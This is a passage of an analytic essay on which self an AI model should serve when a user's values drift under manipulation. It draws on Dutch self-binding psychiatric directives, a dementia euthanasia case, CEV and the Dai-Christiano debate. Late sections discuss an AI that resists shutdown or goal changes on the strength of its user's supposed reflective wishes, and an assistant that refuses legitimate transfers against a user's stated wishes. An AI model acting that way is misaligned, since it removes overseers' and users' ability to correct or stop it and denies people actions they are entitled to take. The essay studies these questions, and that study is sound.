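This lag explains why stronger anchoring did worse in the paper's model. Besides faster updates, the paper proposes adaptive alignment, which weakens the anchoring when the user's values are far from those that suit society and restores it once the user has caught up.

The case against anchoring assumes that society is moving in the right direction. If Ana's surroundings are the movement's suppers, the same formula describes an anchor that slows her capture, and adaptive alignment would weaken that anchor most while her values were still furthest from the movement's. The paper acknowledges that its model can't distinguish useful drift from harmful drift, and adds that a stronger attachment to past preferences might sometimes protect people, for example if society were moving towards weaker protection of human rights.

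## Advance instructions in psychiatry and dementia: letting an earlier self decide

An AI that serves Bob's initial self resists outside influence only if somebody recorded that self's wishes in time. Doctors have experience with such records. They must normally defer to patients who have the mental capacity to decide about their own care. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* explains that an advance directive is a set of instructions a patient leaves in case she loses that capacity. In the two practices described here, the patient is awake and can object, which makes her instructions harder to follow than if she were unconscious.

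### Binding oneself to treatment

A person with bipolar disorder has episodes of mania or depression and is often well between them. During an episode she may refuse treatment and act against values she has held for years. While she is well, she can use a self-binding directive to instruct doctors to treat her even if she later refuses. People also call it a Ulysses contract, after the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas for release while he listened to the Sirens.

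The Netherlands is one of the few countries with legal rules for these directives. It introduced the rules in 2008 and replaced them in 2020. Under the law, the patient writes the directive with the clinician responsible for her care. They describe the circumstances in which she must receive compulsory care, what that care may include, how long it may last and when it must end. They also set an expiry date for the directive and name the relatives to contact. An independent doctor or another approved expert certifies that she is capable of weighing her own interests. Then she, the clinician and the institution's medical director sign and date the directive.

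A clinician who thinks the moment has come can't start treatment until a judge has ruled. First, a psychiatrist who is independent of the care provider, and who has not treated the patient for at least a year, reports on her condition and whether her disorder is causing serious harm. A public prosecutor then sends the report and the directive to the judge. The judge hears the patient and must rule within three working days, compared with three weeks for most other requests for compulsory care.

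The patient can change or withdraw the directive before it expires, but only by the same steps she took to make it, including the certificate. The Dutch health lawyer Slabbers points out in *De Wet verplichte geestelijke gezondheidszorg* that, in practice, she can do so only while she is competent, so a manic patient can't cancel it until she recovers.

Few patients have a self-binding directive. van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, interviewed seven patients who did, along with thirteen professionals and a policy expert. Some clinicians said a patient can become seriously ill within days, before a court has ruled. A nurse practitioner described a case in which everyone, including the court, agreed that treatment was urgent, but the authorization didn't arrive within three days. In another case, hospital ward staff learned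 only after a week that their patient had requested immediate medication in a directive.

It was also hard to judge when a directive should take effect. One patient's directive allowed for "a bit of excitement", and the patient admitted that it is difficult to say when excitement becomes illness. Another patient's sister called to warn that things were going wrong. The staff replied that they had seen the patient the day before and nothing was the matter, but within a few weeks it was clear that she was right. Clinicians at least know what mania looks like and can compare an episode with the patient's earlier ones, whereas an assistant trying to detect manipulation has no such pattern to go by.

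The people van Melle and colleagues interviewed nevertheless thought the benefits outweighed the problems. Some said a directive can even prevent compulsory care, by reminding patients of what they wanted and persuading them to accept treatment voluntarily. This approval is not surprising, since the researchers looked for people who already used directives.

### Why patients want to be overruled

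In *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021) report a much larger survey of patients without such a law. They analysed answers from 932 people with bipolar disorder, reached through a British charity. Seventy-seven percent thought it was a good idea to respect a person's advance care plan even if she no longer agrees with it during an episode, 13 percent were neutral and 10 percent were against it.

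Of these people, 565 gave reasons clear enough to analyse. Among the 463 supporters in this group, 89 percent said that illness distorts their thinking. Only 13 percent mentioned practical benefits such as getting treatment in time. One wrote that they wanted to die when depressed but not when well. Several described the ill self as a different person.

Half of the 65 opponents had practical worries, for example that the plan might be out of date by the time someone used it. Forty percent argued that what they think when they are ill can be valid, and the same proportion objected that overruling it would violate their rights or dignity. One person enjoyed being manic, got important things done in that state, and expected a psychiatrist to press for a directive against it anyway. More information about mania would not settle that disagreement, because the patient and the psychiatrist value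 the same episodes differently.

One undecided respondent asked how anyone could know that the writer had not been befriended for financial gain. This is close to Ana's situation, but only four people mentioned pressure from relatives, clinicians or others.

The response rate was below 6 percent, and people who care about advance planning were probably more likely to answer. But many respondents knew what they would be agreeing to. Among those who gave reasons, 62 percent had been in hospital for their mental health and 34 percent had been detained against their will. Detention was somewhat more common among supporters (36 percent) than among opponents (25 percent).

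Most respondents assumed that a directive would apply only after the patient had lost the capacity to decide about treatment. Some theorists would let it apply regardless of capacity, a proposal that Gergel and colleagues call the most controversial. Ana would need that kind of directive, because her ability to make decisions is unimpaired in September.

### A euthanasia request in The Hague

In 2016, a geriatrician in a nursing home in The Hague ended the life of a 74-year-old woman with advanced Alzheimer's disease. *Mutatis mutandis … On Euthanasia and Advanced Dementia in the Netherlands* (Buijsen, 2022) traces the case back to the woman's mother, who had spent many years with dementia in a nursing home. The daughter was determined to avoid this. Soon after her own diagnosis, she wrote that she wanted euthanasia when she could no longer live at home with her husband but was still somewhat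 competent. About two and a half years later, she changed the wording to "when I consider the time right".

That time never clearly came. In her last year at home she often said that she wanted to die, but not yet. When she moved into the nursing home, her husband asked the geriatrician there to act on the written request. The geriatrician asked her several times whether she wanted to die, and she answered that things had not got that bad.

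The doctor consulted two independent physicians and secretly put a sedative in the woman's coffee so that she could not resist. While the doctor was injecting the drugs, the woman woke and tried to sit up. Her family helped hold her down until the doctor had finished.

The committee that reviews euthanasia cases found that the doctor had broken the rules. The two versions of the request contradicted each other, and it was unclear whether the woman had meant the document to replace a spoken request. A disciplinary board reprimanded the doctor, and an appeal board reduced the reprimand to a warning. Prosecutors also brought a criminal case, the first since the Dutch euthanasia law took effect in 2002. The District Court found that the doctor had acted with due care, and in April 2020 the Supreme Court upheld that judgment and set aside the disciplinary decision.

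In its summary of the ruling, the Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2020) confirmed that a doctor may act on a written request for euthanasia when dementia has left the patient unable to form or express a will. The request must specifically cover that situation, but the doctor may interpret it using other evidence of what the patient intended. The woman's inconsistent wording therefore did not invalidate her request, since she had clearly named the move to a nursing home as the time to carry it out. A doctor also doesn't have to treat every spoken "no" as a withdrawal of the request once the patient has lost the ability to form a will.

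Besides having made the earlier request, the patient must be suffering unbearably, and her words or behaviour may show that her condition isn't the one she wrote about. In *Supreme Court rules on the first prosecution of a Dutch doctor*, the medical ethicists Asscher and van de Vathorst (2020) conclude that a patient who seems content can't qualify, whatever she wrote. A patient who is still competent can withdraw her request, in speech or otherwise. Doctors are never obliged to carry out such a request.

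The earlier self makes the request in a written directive, and the later self's condition determines whether anyone may act on it. Of the 947 euthanasia cases involving dementia that doctors reported from 2012 to 2019, only 14 relied on such a directive. After the ruling, the review committees changed their guidance to give doctors room for interpretation, as DutchNews.nl (2020) reported.

Buijsen objects that the Supreme Court relied on parliamentary papers about twenty years old and ignored fundamental rights, including the right to life. He also points out that nobody discovered why the woman had changed her request. She may have wanted to keep the decision for herself, in which case the doctor overrode the last instruction she gave while competent. The District Court had rejected this reading because it would have made the document a mere announcement that she might ask for euthanasia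 later. That is a reasonable argument about what people usually intend by such documents, but it doesn't show what this woman intended.

### Dworkin and Dresser

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin had defended the authority of the earlier self long before this case. In *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (1986), he distinguishes between seeing a person with dementia as she is now and seeing her in the light of her whole life, of which dementia is the last stage. Dworkin believes that she is still the same person, so her earlier decisions are about her own life, though some philosophers think that severe dementia leaves a new person in the old one's place.

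*Consent for others* summarizes his later distinction between experiential and critical interests. Experiential interests concern how life feels at the moment, while critical interests concern what a person values, such as living in a way she considers dignified. A critical interest can be satisfied even if she can no longer understand it, much as a promise to someone can be kept without her knowledge.

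Dworkin's best-known example is based on a real patient called Margo. She painted the same picture every day and read a mystery novel in no apparent order, and a medical student who met her thought she was one of the happiest people he had known. Dworkin asks us to suppose Margo had signed a directive refusing life-saving treatment if she developed dementia. He would follow it even though she is happy, because it was her own decision and because he thinks it serves the interests that matter most over her whole life.

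The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser disagrees. In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), she argues that doctors should sometimes disregard directives to hasten death when patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives. She gives several reasons in *Advance Care Planning*. People who write directives face obstacles to making an informed choice, and they are poor at predicting what life with dementia will be like. Following their instructions can harm the patient who has to live with them, which may amount to discrimination against the later self. In *Dementia, disability and advance medical directives* (2018), she adds that society has moral and legal duties to protect people with disabilities, and that Margo is now one of them.

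The Supreme Court's ruling accepts Dworkin's view that a competent person can decide for the patient she will become, but its suffering requirement would protect Margo, as Dresser wants. A similar requirement would not help the earlier Ana, because Ana seems contented in September. If an earlier self could prevail only over a later self in visible distress, the movement would be free to take her money.

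Neither Dworkin's nor Dresser's argument applies to Ana without changes. Dworkin assumes that patients with severe dementia can no longer form critical interests. The philosopher Jaworska, in *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, disputes this even for some people with Alzheimer's disease, who in her view can still value things and not merely enjoy them. Ana can certainly still value things, so both the earlier and the later Ana have critical interests, and Dworkin's argument gives no automatic reason to prefer the earlier ones. Dresser's concern for the person who will live with the decision supports both the devoted Ana who wants to give and the Ana who will be eighty and may have no money for a carer, so it doesn't settle the question either.

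### Parfit's Russian nobleman

Illness and dementia make it easier to discount what the later person says. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines a case that involves neither. A young Russian socialist in the nineteenth century expects to inherit vast estates. He means to give the land to the peasants, but he fears that his ideals will fade before he inherits. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks her to. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should regard the man who asks as a corrupted later self.

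Years later, he does ask. Parfit thinks she might reasonably feel bound to the young man she married, and feel that the middle-aged man cannot release her.

The older man has not lost his reason, and nobody has manipulated him. He may have become selfish, or he may have learned something about land reform. If he is still the same person, as Dworkin would say, it seems he can release his wife from her promise to him. If he is someone else, the young man seems to have had no right to give away his land.

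The device would also work for any set of values. The captured Ana could use it in September, with the woman from the choir in the wife's role, to prevent herself from stopping the payments if she later left the movement.

### Who gets to endorse the override

Someone treated against her will during a manic episode usually recovers and can then say whether the doctors were right. Gergel and colleagues mention a small body of research in which a substantial proportion of patients later considered their involuntary treatment justified. A patient who disagrees can rewrite her directive before the next episode. One of the Dutch patients added details after each illness, including which medicines she liked and disliked. She had been both well and ill, so she knew what she was choosing between.

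A patient with advanced dementia never gives such a verdict, and a convert's may stay hostile for the rest of her life. If the assistant refuses Ana's transfer in September, she will object then and probably again the following year, and she will never thank it unless she leaves the movement. Her objections don't prove that the assistant was wrong, because the movement has taught her to make them. But she would have objected in the same way if the assistant had mistakenly blocked her gift to a religious order, so it can't use her objections to tell when it has made a mistake.

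The earlier Ana also knows less than the patient does. In January she has never belonged to the movement, so any directive she writes is for a later self whose experiences she can only imagine. Dresser's doubts about people's ability to predict life with dementia apply here too.

Both medical practices would also let Ana withdraw her directive. A competent psychiatric patient can withdraw hers, and a competent person who changes her mind has withdrawn her euthanasia request. If Ana's directive still bound her in September, it would therefore give her earlier self more authority than Dutch law gives a patient's earlier self.

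### A directive for Alice and one for Ana

In Carroll and colleagues' example, Alice tells her assistant to refuse her future requests for unhealthy food. She resembles the psychiatric patient more than Ana does, because a craving passes and by the next morning she can say whether she is glad the assistant refused. But her instruction is too crude to follow, because it doesn't define unhealthy food, makes no exception for occasions such as birthdays, and would still apply if she decided after long thought that she would rather eat what she likes.

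A workable directive needs at least a scope, a trigger, a witness, an expiry date and a rule for amending it. The table below shows how Dutch psychiatric law handles these points and how Alice and Ana might.

| | Dutch psychiatric directive | Alice's food | Ana's savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Named forms of care, for a maximum period | Orders from ten listed restaurants | All gifts and loans above a total of 20,000 euros a year |
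| Trigger | Circumstances she described, which a psychiatrist assesses and a judge reviews | An order from the list on any day except Saturday | A request that would exceed the limit |
| Witness | An independent expert certifies capacity, and two clinicians sign | None | An old friend and a notary, neither of whom stands to gain |
| Expiry | A date set in the directive | Three months | Two years |
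| Amendment | Same steps as for making it | Any morning, with effect from the next day | Both witnesses agree after talking to Ana alone |

The trigger has to be something the assistant can observe, such as the size of a payment. If Ana wrote "refuse if someone has manipulated me", the assistant would need a test for manipulation, and nobody has one. The limit must also cover all recipients together. Otherwise the movement could set up twenty organizations, have each accept 20,000 euros, and take the whole 400,000 within a year.

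Ana's daughter would have a conflict of interest as a witness, because she will inherit whatever her mother doesn't give away. The Dutch rule that the psychiatrist must be independent of the care provider guards against a similar conflict. The directive does not restrict most of Ana's life. She can go to the suppers, cancel the theatre and give the movement 20,000 euros a year, which comes to a tenth of her savings over the two years.

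The Ana who joins a religious order can have her gift approved as soon as both witnesses have heard her reasons. If they refuse, she must wait sixteen months from September under a directive made in January of the first year, which is a real but limited loss for someone who has legitimately changed. The captured Ana would wait just as long, and if she is still devoted to the movement by then, the directive will only have delayed the transfer.

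The directive also binds only the assistant, so Ana could still go to her bank and order the payment herself. By Leggatt's reasoning in the Philipp case, the bank would have to make it. To prevent that, she would have to give up some control over the money, as the nobleman did with his land, for example by keeping it in an account that requires a second signature.

### How a manipulator gets around it

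The best time for people to write a directive is before anyone has tried to influence them, but that is also when they see the least need for one. Suppose that Ana writes hers in August. She tells the assistant to pay the movement every month and to ignore her if she ever loses her faith. An independent expert would probably certify that she has capacity, because she is calm, understands the document and can explain what she wants. A capacity test detects an inability to decide, which Ana does not have. If she leaves the movement two years later, the assistant will refuse to stop the payments because of instructions she wrote under the movement's influence, and she will be worse off than if she had written no directive.

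Matthé Scholten, a researcher at Ruhr-Universität Bochum who has studied self-binding directives, recommends drawing them up with a neutral party present. A Dutch psychologist interviewed by van Melle and colleagues suggested that a relative and a professional should each check the other's influence on the patient. Both measures help when someone is pressing the patient to sign. They help less against influence built up over months of suppers, because by August Ana no longer needs anyone beside her to tell her what to write. A neutral person would have to ask how she came to want what she wrote and talk to people who knew her before the suppers began.

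A directive made in time can still fail because of its amendment rule. In June, Ana asks the assistant to replace her old friend as a witness with the woman from the choir. The request involves no money and looks routine, much like her request to hold back her daughter's messages until the evening. If the assistant agrees, the movement controls half of the safeguard before Ana has asked for any large payment. The directive must therefore treat a change of witness as an amendment that requires the existing witnesses' consent.

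The movement could then try to win over the witnesses. Suppose, for illustration, that it has a 20 percent chance of persuading each one, independently of the other, and that each witness also has a 20 percent chance of wrongly refusing a legitimate change. If both must consent, the movement succeeds 4 percent of the time, but at least one witness blocks the Ana who joins the religious order 36 percent of the time. If only one must consent, the movement succeeds 36 percent of the time and the legitimate change fails 4 percent of the time. Adding witnesses or changing the voting rule reduces the errors for one Ana and increases them for the other. The witnesses' decisions may also not be independent, since friends in the same choir may attend the same suppers.

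Ana could forbid all amendments, so the movement would have no amendment rule to exploit. But until the directive expired, she could not correct a mistake in it or the effects of any influence already acting on her when she wrote it.

### The problem with asking only once

Even without a manipulator, a directive written on one January afternoon might not record what Ana values. *Moral Change or Noise?* measured how much people's moral judgments vary over a short time. In each session, participants made 60 choices about which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in features such as their number of dependent children, years on the waiting list and past violent crimes. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the details in a different order so that people would not recognize them.

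The researchers analysed the 404 people who completed at least three sessions within about two weeks. On average, they changed their answers to the repeated pairs between 6 and 20 percent of the time, depending on the pair, and more often when the choice was hard. Those who took longer to answer were, if anything, less consistent, so carelessness can't be the whole explanation.

Some of the variation is probably random, and asking again reduces it. Suppose Ana answers 50 questions about her values, and each answer has a 10 percent chance of differing from the one she usually gives. In a single session, the assistant would record about five unusual answers. If it asked each question three times and kept the majority answer, it would record between one and two. If all 50 questions were hard and the chance were 20 percent, the number would fall only from about ten to about five. The questions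 that matter most in a directive, such as whether to put a daughter's inheritance before a cause, are likely to be among the hard ones.

Repetition doesn't help when the person is really changing. Some participants came to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. They might have been getting tired or working out what mattered to them, and their choices alone could not show which. Others kept changing how much weight they gave to each feature. Models trained on a person's own earlier choices made wrong predictions about 16 percentage points more often for this least stable group than for the most stable group, and in most of the tests the models' errors increased with time. An assistant that relied on a record of such a person's values from January could make more mistakes about her each month, even if nobody had tried to influence her. If it updated its record by asking Ana again through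 the spring, it would record what the movement was teaching her.

*Moral Change or Noise?* recommends collecting people's reasons as well as their choices. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues likewise argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, so a list of preferences leaves out the reasons and values behind them. Reasons can also help when a directive is unclear. In the case in The Hague, the story of the woman's mother explained what the woman feared, although the wording of her directive left the timing unclear.

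Ana's directive could therefore state that she is keeping the money to pay for care in old age and to leave something to her daughter. If a religious order promised to house and nurse her until she died, she would no longer need the money for care, and the witnesses would only have to discuss the inheritance with her. The movement has made no such promise. If she instead tells the witnesses, as she told the assistant, that security now seems a small thing to have lived for, they will know which value has changed but will still have to decide whether the change was legitimate.

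## Coherent extrapolated volition and other idealized anchors

The witnesses to Ana's directive may know exactly which of her values changed and still lack a standard for deciding whether the change was legitimate. One such standard is her idealized preferences, meaning what she would want if she had fuller information and reflected better. An assistant with this anchor would treat her September instruction as evidence of what she would want on reflection, and other evidence could outweigh it, so a manipulator who changed her present wishes would not automatically redirect the assistant. The assistant could also let her change for good reasons, because on reflection she might approve of a religious order that she had never considered in January.

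Applied to Bob's feed, this approach is privileged reward with Bob's reflective self as the judge, so it needs a method for finding out what that self wants.

### Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a man called Fred who wants a diamond. Fred guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition, because Fred would choose box B if he knew where the diamond was.

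In harder cases, an AI would start from a complete readout of the person's brain or an approximate model of their mind. It would add what it knows about the world and predict what the person would want under better conditions. Yudkowsky describes these as the wishes we would have if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up farther together. The last condition means that the AI models people developing together rather than in isolation. The AI also leaves out any desire that the person would not want it to count.

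A person's extrapolated volition can differ from what he sincerely says he wants. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. The AI examines Fred's mind and finds that he hates Steve, that his stated reason is a rationalization, and that he believes hatred never justifies killing. It predicts that Fred would be horrified at the plan if he felt less hatred, and concludes that the killing is not part of his volition.

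Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to keep track of how far its prediction had moved from the actual person. The distance is short if Fred would agree as soon as someone explained the result, and long if he would find it incomprehensible. If the prediction is too uncertain or contradicts itself, Yudkowsky wanted the AI to leave the question open or shut itself down safely rather than guess. He first proposed making it easier for distant future selves to forbid something than to demand it, but decided in the same essay that this rule might not belong in the starting procedure.

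The word "coherent" refers to agreement among people, because Yudkowsky designed the procedure for a superintelligence acting for all of humanity. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement, limits the AI to what most people, once extrapolated, would predictably want. Nearly everyone might agree that they don't want to be turned into paperclips but disagree about the best pizza toppings. Humanity's volition might therefore forbid manipulation in general without settling where Ana's savings should go, so her assistant needs the extrapolated volition of one person.

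Yudkowsky would probably object to what Ana's assistant did. He thinks that between friends, Fred settles the matter by saying he has heard the argument and still disagrees, because people extrapolate badly and are too fond of meddling. He doesn't extend this rule to powerful machines. If a genie explains why Fred's wish is dangerous, and grants it anyway when Fred tells it to stop talking back, Yudkowsky sees little moral difference between that and shooting Fred. Ana's assistant likewise warned her, listened to her answer and paid, although she risked losing her savings rather than her life.

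### Christiano's preferences on reflection

Christiano wants an AI to apply idealized reflection to fewer questions. In his discussion with Dai under the strategy-stealing essay, he separates the preferences people state when asked from those they would have after idealized reflection. He wants the AI to serve the reflective preferences, but mainly those about the near future, such as staying in control, being well informed and having useful resources. The AI wouldn't first work out the user's ultimate values and then pursue them, because he thinks it is much safer for it to get into a good position and ask the user later.

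Dai reconstructed the procedure roughly as follows. The AI learns from the real person how they would want to deliberate. It considers an action together with an explanation of it, and predicts whether the person, after deliberating in that way and perhaps with help from other AIs, would judge the action good. If so, it acts. Christiano himself leaves the process of reflection open. He calls the target a person's "actual preferences" and regards reflection as the best available way to find them, since any better method could become part of the reflection. (Some AI companies' rules for their assistants also refer to what a user would endorse on reflection.)

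This AI would be reluctant to send Ana's 400,000 euros to the movement, because she would lose most of her control over her future. But it usually resolves doubt by waiting and asking her, and she would answer according to the values that manipulation has given her.

### Dai's idealized humans

Dai proposed protecting the people who do the reflecting. They would be whole-brain emulations (detailed computer simulations of human brains) living together in a familiar and supportive virtual environment. No powerful outsider could reach them, and they would face strange situations only when they felt ready. The AI's ultimate goal would be whatever this group settled on after reflection.

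Nobody has the computing power to run such a group, so Dai added an interim step. The designers tell the AI that learning from real people is, for now, a good way to estimate what the idealized people would want, so the AI starts by learning from its users. As it becomes more capable, it estimates the idealized people's conclusions directly and relies less on the users. If the users have become corrupted in the meantime, the AI may be able to notice the corruption and correct for it.

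### Running Ana through both starting points

Dai's environment keeps manipulators out once the simulation begins, but it can't remove influence that had already affected the simulated person. The assistant might start the simulation from a record of Ana in January, before the first supper, or from Ana as she is in September. The table applies Yudkowsky's conditions to both starting points.

| Condition | Starting from January | Starting from September |
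|---|---|---|
| She knows more | She learns who her hosts are before she has friends among them | She already knows about the complaints, but learns how her hosts planned her conversion |
| She thinks longer | She weighs her old age, her daughter and causes she might support | She works out what devotion requires, and dismisses doubt as selfishness |
| She is more the person she wishes to be | More generous, perhaps, and still a good mother | Freer of doubt and of her old attachments |
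| She reflects in company | With her daughter and old friends | With the movement, if she chooses the company |
| Likely result | She keeps most of the money | She gives it away, unless the new facts break her trust |

Reflection that starts from September could undo part of the capture. Ana might think that her friends in the movement were cold to her because she had hurt them. If she learned that the movement trains members to be cold to newcomers who see old friends, she might feel about her devotion as the reflective Fred feels about his hatred. That information, which the assistant never gave her, is a stronger test of her devotion than the complaints of former members.

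If her devotion survived the disclosure, another year of reflection would probably make it more thorough and better argued, because she would be reasoning from the premise that doubt is selfish. The procedure also follows her wishes about how to extrapolate her, so she could have it exclude her remaining worry about old age as a weakness she wants to outgrow.

A manipulator who wants to capture an idealized anchor that starts from Ana's present self therefore has to change what she wants, how she thinks she should reflect, and what kind of person she hopes to become. That is harder than talking someone into a single payment, but the movement had done much of it by the summer.

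Starting the reflection from January gives much better protection, but most of that protection comes from using the earlier date, which an assistant that serves the initial self also does. Reflection adds room for Ana's values to develop. The assistant could consider how the January Ana would respond to a summer with the religious order. If it concluded that she would come to want that life, it would approve a gift that her earlier stated wishes ruled out. It could also predict wrongly, and Ana would have no easy way to prove it.

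### Different procedures, different Anas

Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, questions whether there is one reflective self to find. He imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. This being shows him its ideal world, full of light bouncing between tiny machines, and says that preferring a world of happy puppies would be a terrible mistake. It can't explain why in terms he can understand, so he can't tell whether it has seen something precious or has stopped caring about anything he cares about.

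He also imagines a novel that has no falsehoods or bad logic but regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist has to decide whether ideal reflection includes reading it, knowing that it looks like brainwashing now but would seem like a revelation afterwards. The suppers pose the same problem for Ana. If the idealized Ana attends them, she may become devoted. If she stays away, someone has decided in advance that they could teach her nothing.

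Carlsmith considers several ways to choose the idealization procedure. One is to give the person full information, but facts don't determine how much weight to give to conflicting values, and someone who learns the same facts in a different order may end up with different values. Another is to follow the person's current ideas about how to reflect, but people are often undecided about this and can be wrong. The choice could also rest on what the idealized person would recommend, but that is circular, and the test is too easy to pass, since someone brainwashed into wanting only paperclips would probably say the brainwashing had shown them the truth.

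One reply is that the procedures may agree on much. Few of a person's possible idealized selves would devote their lives to eating bricks, and a concept can be useful without sharp boundaries. Starting from the person's values in January, most reasonable procedures might well reject giving everything to hosts who concealed who they were. They would probably disagree more about the religious order, where the assistant most needs guidance.

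*Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* makes use of the disagreement. It proposes simulating versions of a person from various starting times and along different paths, then letting some of them vote and bargain in a parliament. Suppose the movement captured Ana in April, her assistant appoints one delegate for each of the last 60 months, and reflection leaves each delegate's loyalties unchanged. In September, 6 of the 60 delegates support the transfer. Each month a new captured delegate replaces the oldest one, so the movement gains a majority in October two years later. The Ana who joins the order would face a similar delay.

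Carlsmith concludes that hypothetical selves have authority only if the actual person gives it to them, and that people must partly create their values by choosing. This account is attractive for an ordinary life, but in Ana's case it leaves the choice of anchor to Ana as she is in September, when she gives the order.

### Comparing lives from the inside

Philosophers have studied a similar idea as a definition of what is good for a person. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) traces its development. The simplest version is that something is good for a person if and only if she desires it. This fails when she desires a drug without knowing what it will do to her. Full-information theories therefore define her good by the desires she would have if she knew about all the lives open to her, could understand that information, had experienced those lives, and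 reasoned well about how to achieve her ends.

A person's fully informed self might be too different from the actual person for its desires to be a good guide to his interests. A labourer who never studied mathematics gains little from attempting the theorems that his fully informed self would enjoy proving. The philosopher Peter Railton therefore asked what the informed self would want the actual person to want, given that person's situation.

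In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel (1994) called the full-information approach unworkable, and the philosopher Connie Rosati made a related argument. The adviser must know what each life is like from the inside, but some points of view can't be held together. Nobody can experience a supper as a trusting newcomer and as a disillusioned former member at the same time.

In Sobel's argument, as Gwern's *Against utilitarianism* reconstructs it, the adviser might live the lives one after another, with or without remembering the earlier ones. An adviser who remembers them knows too much to experience a later life as its owner would. If the adviser forgets them, each verdict comes from a different state of knowledge, and the verdicts may contradict each other.

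Gwern replies that the argument requires an adviser who never makes mistakes, which no ethical system can supply. Stephen Campbell, in a master's thesis that Gwern discusses, proposes comparing lives in pairs and using points to break ties. This ranking could be accurate without being precise, like a ranking of ice cream flavours. Anton Tupa argues in a doctoral thesis that one can assess a life well without adopting its point of view. A commenter on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* adds that the philosophers were defining what is good, whereas Yudkowsky wanted reliable advice about what to do. An approximate adviser can still give useful advice, even though a definition that relies on an impossible adviser fails.

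These replies largely answer the objection for an assistant that has to compare only a few lives, but they don't remove the conflict between those lives. The Ana who kept her savings and the Ana who gave them away may each prefer her own life, and a points system then needs weights that neither can supply impartially.

### An adviser with interests of its own

The informed self may also want things for the actual person that aren't good for her. Shemmer compares this with a man who wants his neighbour to clean their shared path more often because it suits him. Requiring the informed self to be benevolent would make the theory circular, because benevolence means promoting someone's well-being, which the theory was supposed to define. Sobel suggested that an ideal adviser might despise ordinary people for their limitations and wish them dead. Dai saw a similar risk that idealized humans might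 look after themselves instead of the real people they represent. Christiano accepts that reflection would be a poor guide if the reflective self were selfish and opposed to the present one.

Shemmer proposes that the informed self's advice must be justifiable, at least in principle, to someone the actual person reasonably trusts. Suppose the informed self undergoes a religious conversion that the facts permit but don't require. He wants the actual person to convert too, although this would be unreasonable from the actual person's point of view. Under Shemmer's constraint, he can't justifiably want this.

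This constraint would stop an assistant from pushing Ana into a religious order merely because one of her simulated selves had joined it. It is less helpful once she has been captured, because she trusts the woman from the choir and the assistant would have to decide whether that trust is reasonable. Shemmer doesn't think the constraint rescues the theory, because the constrained theory no longer matches what people ordinarily mean by well-being.

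### What someone learns by going through it

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected to Dai that people who reflect in a safe place may miss what others learn from experience. His example was the journalist Christopher Hitchens, who had considered waterboarding an acceptable interrogation technique. Hitchens accepted an offer to be waterboarded to see if it would change his mind, and it quickly did. He must already have known that it was very unpleasant, but undergoing it taught him something descriptions had not. Shah therefore trusted real people in a situation more than idealized people thinking about it from afar.

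Dai replied that idealized people could choose to be waterboarded too, once they had found a safe way to do it. Unlike real people, they don't have to face new experiences before they are ready. Christiano made a similar point, and Shah withdrew the claim about trusting real people more. Shah still thought that idealized people might decline a painful experience even when they needed it to judge well for someone else.

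The reply works better for waterboarding than for Ana's suppers. Hitchens could stop and then think about the experience with his judgment intact, but the suppers work by changing the judgment Ana would use to assess them. An idealized Ana could attend one evening, stay away for a month and discuss it with her daughter, but she would not learn what it is like to belong. If she stayed the whole year, the procedure would need a rule for deciding whether to believe her afterward, which is the same decision the assistant already faces in September.

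### Loyalty to the reflective self

An AI that serves the reflective Ana has to disobey the actual Ana when the two disagree. In 2019, Dai and Christiano debated whether such an AI is still corrigible. Christiano argued that corrigibility itself requires some idealization. A user can't always tell whether she is in control, so an AI that helps her stay in control must use the understanding of "control" that she would have on reflection. He expected an AI that understood people well to usually be right if it decided not to be corrigible. Another commenter, Issa Rice, found this puzzling because reflection is supposed to change people's minds, so the present user will often be unhappy with an AI that follows her reflective self.

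Dai then considered an off switch. If an AI concludes that its user would, on reflection, want it to keep running, it will resist when she tries to turn it off, even though its conclusion may be wrong. Christiano answered that people might, on reflection, prefer an AI that isn't corrigible. He thought designers might want to enforce corrigibility anyway, as a safeguard against error.

Dai replied that, besides learning that users want it to be corrigible, an AI must learn the right way to reflect and begin from the right state of the right person's mind. Christiano agreed that the AI still has to be trying to do the right thing, and thought that not trying was the main way it could fail. Dai had in mind an AI that misreads its user, but an AI that reads the captured Ana perfectly would also begin from a state of mind that the movement has shaped.

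Enforced corrigibility gives the movement another opportunity, because Ana can tell the assistant to stop consulting her reflective self and it must comply. Dai's earlier proposal for idealized humans avoids this by accepting the opposite risk. Under that proposal, the AI should assume that its users might become corrupt at any time without its noticing. It should not wait for them to start contradicting each other, because they could all be corrupted in the same direction. It should protect itself from them and resist any attempt to change its ultimate goal, which is the kind of resistance Soares and colleagues wanted to prevent.

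Suppose 1,000 people ask their assistants to give away their savings. A manipulator has captured 50 of them, the other 950 have changed their values legitimately, and the assistants judge 90 percent of each group correctly. They stop 45 captured people and 95 others, so about two thirds of their refusals are mistakes. If users can overrule the assistant, the 95 can correct its mistakes, but the 45 can also send their money to the manipulator. If users can't overrule it, its decision is final for all 140. Better predictions would reduce mistakes, but the AI would still have no independent way to discover the ones it made.

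### An adviser that argues with the user

Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, looks for a position between obeying the user and overruling her. Lang considers personalized AI advisers that help people live by their own values. Such an adviser builds one model of the user as she is and another of her aspirational self, the person she wishes to be, and gives advice meant to bring her closer to that self. Both models draw on interviews and possibly behavioural data, and both can change.

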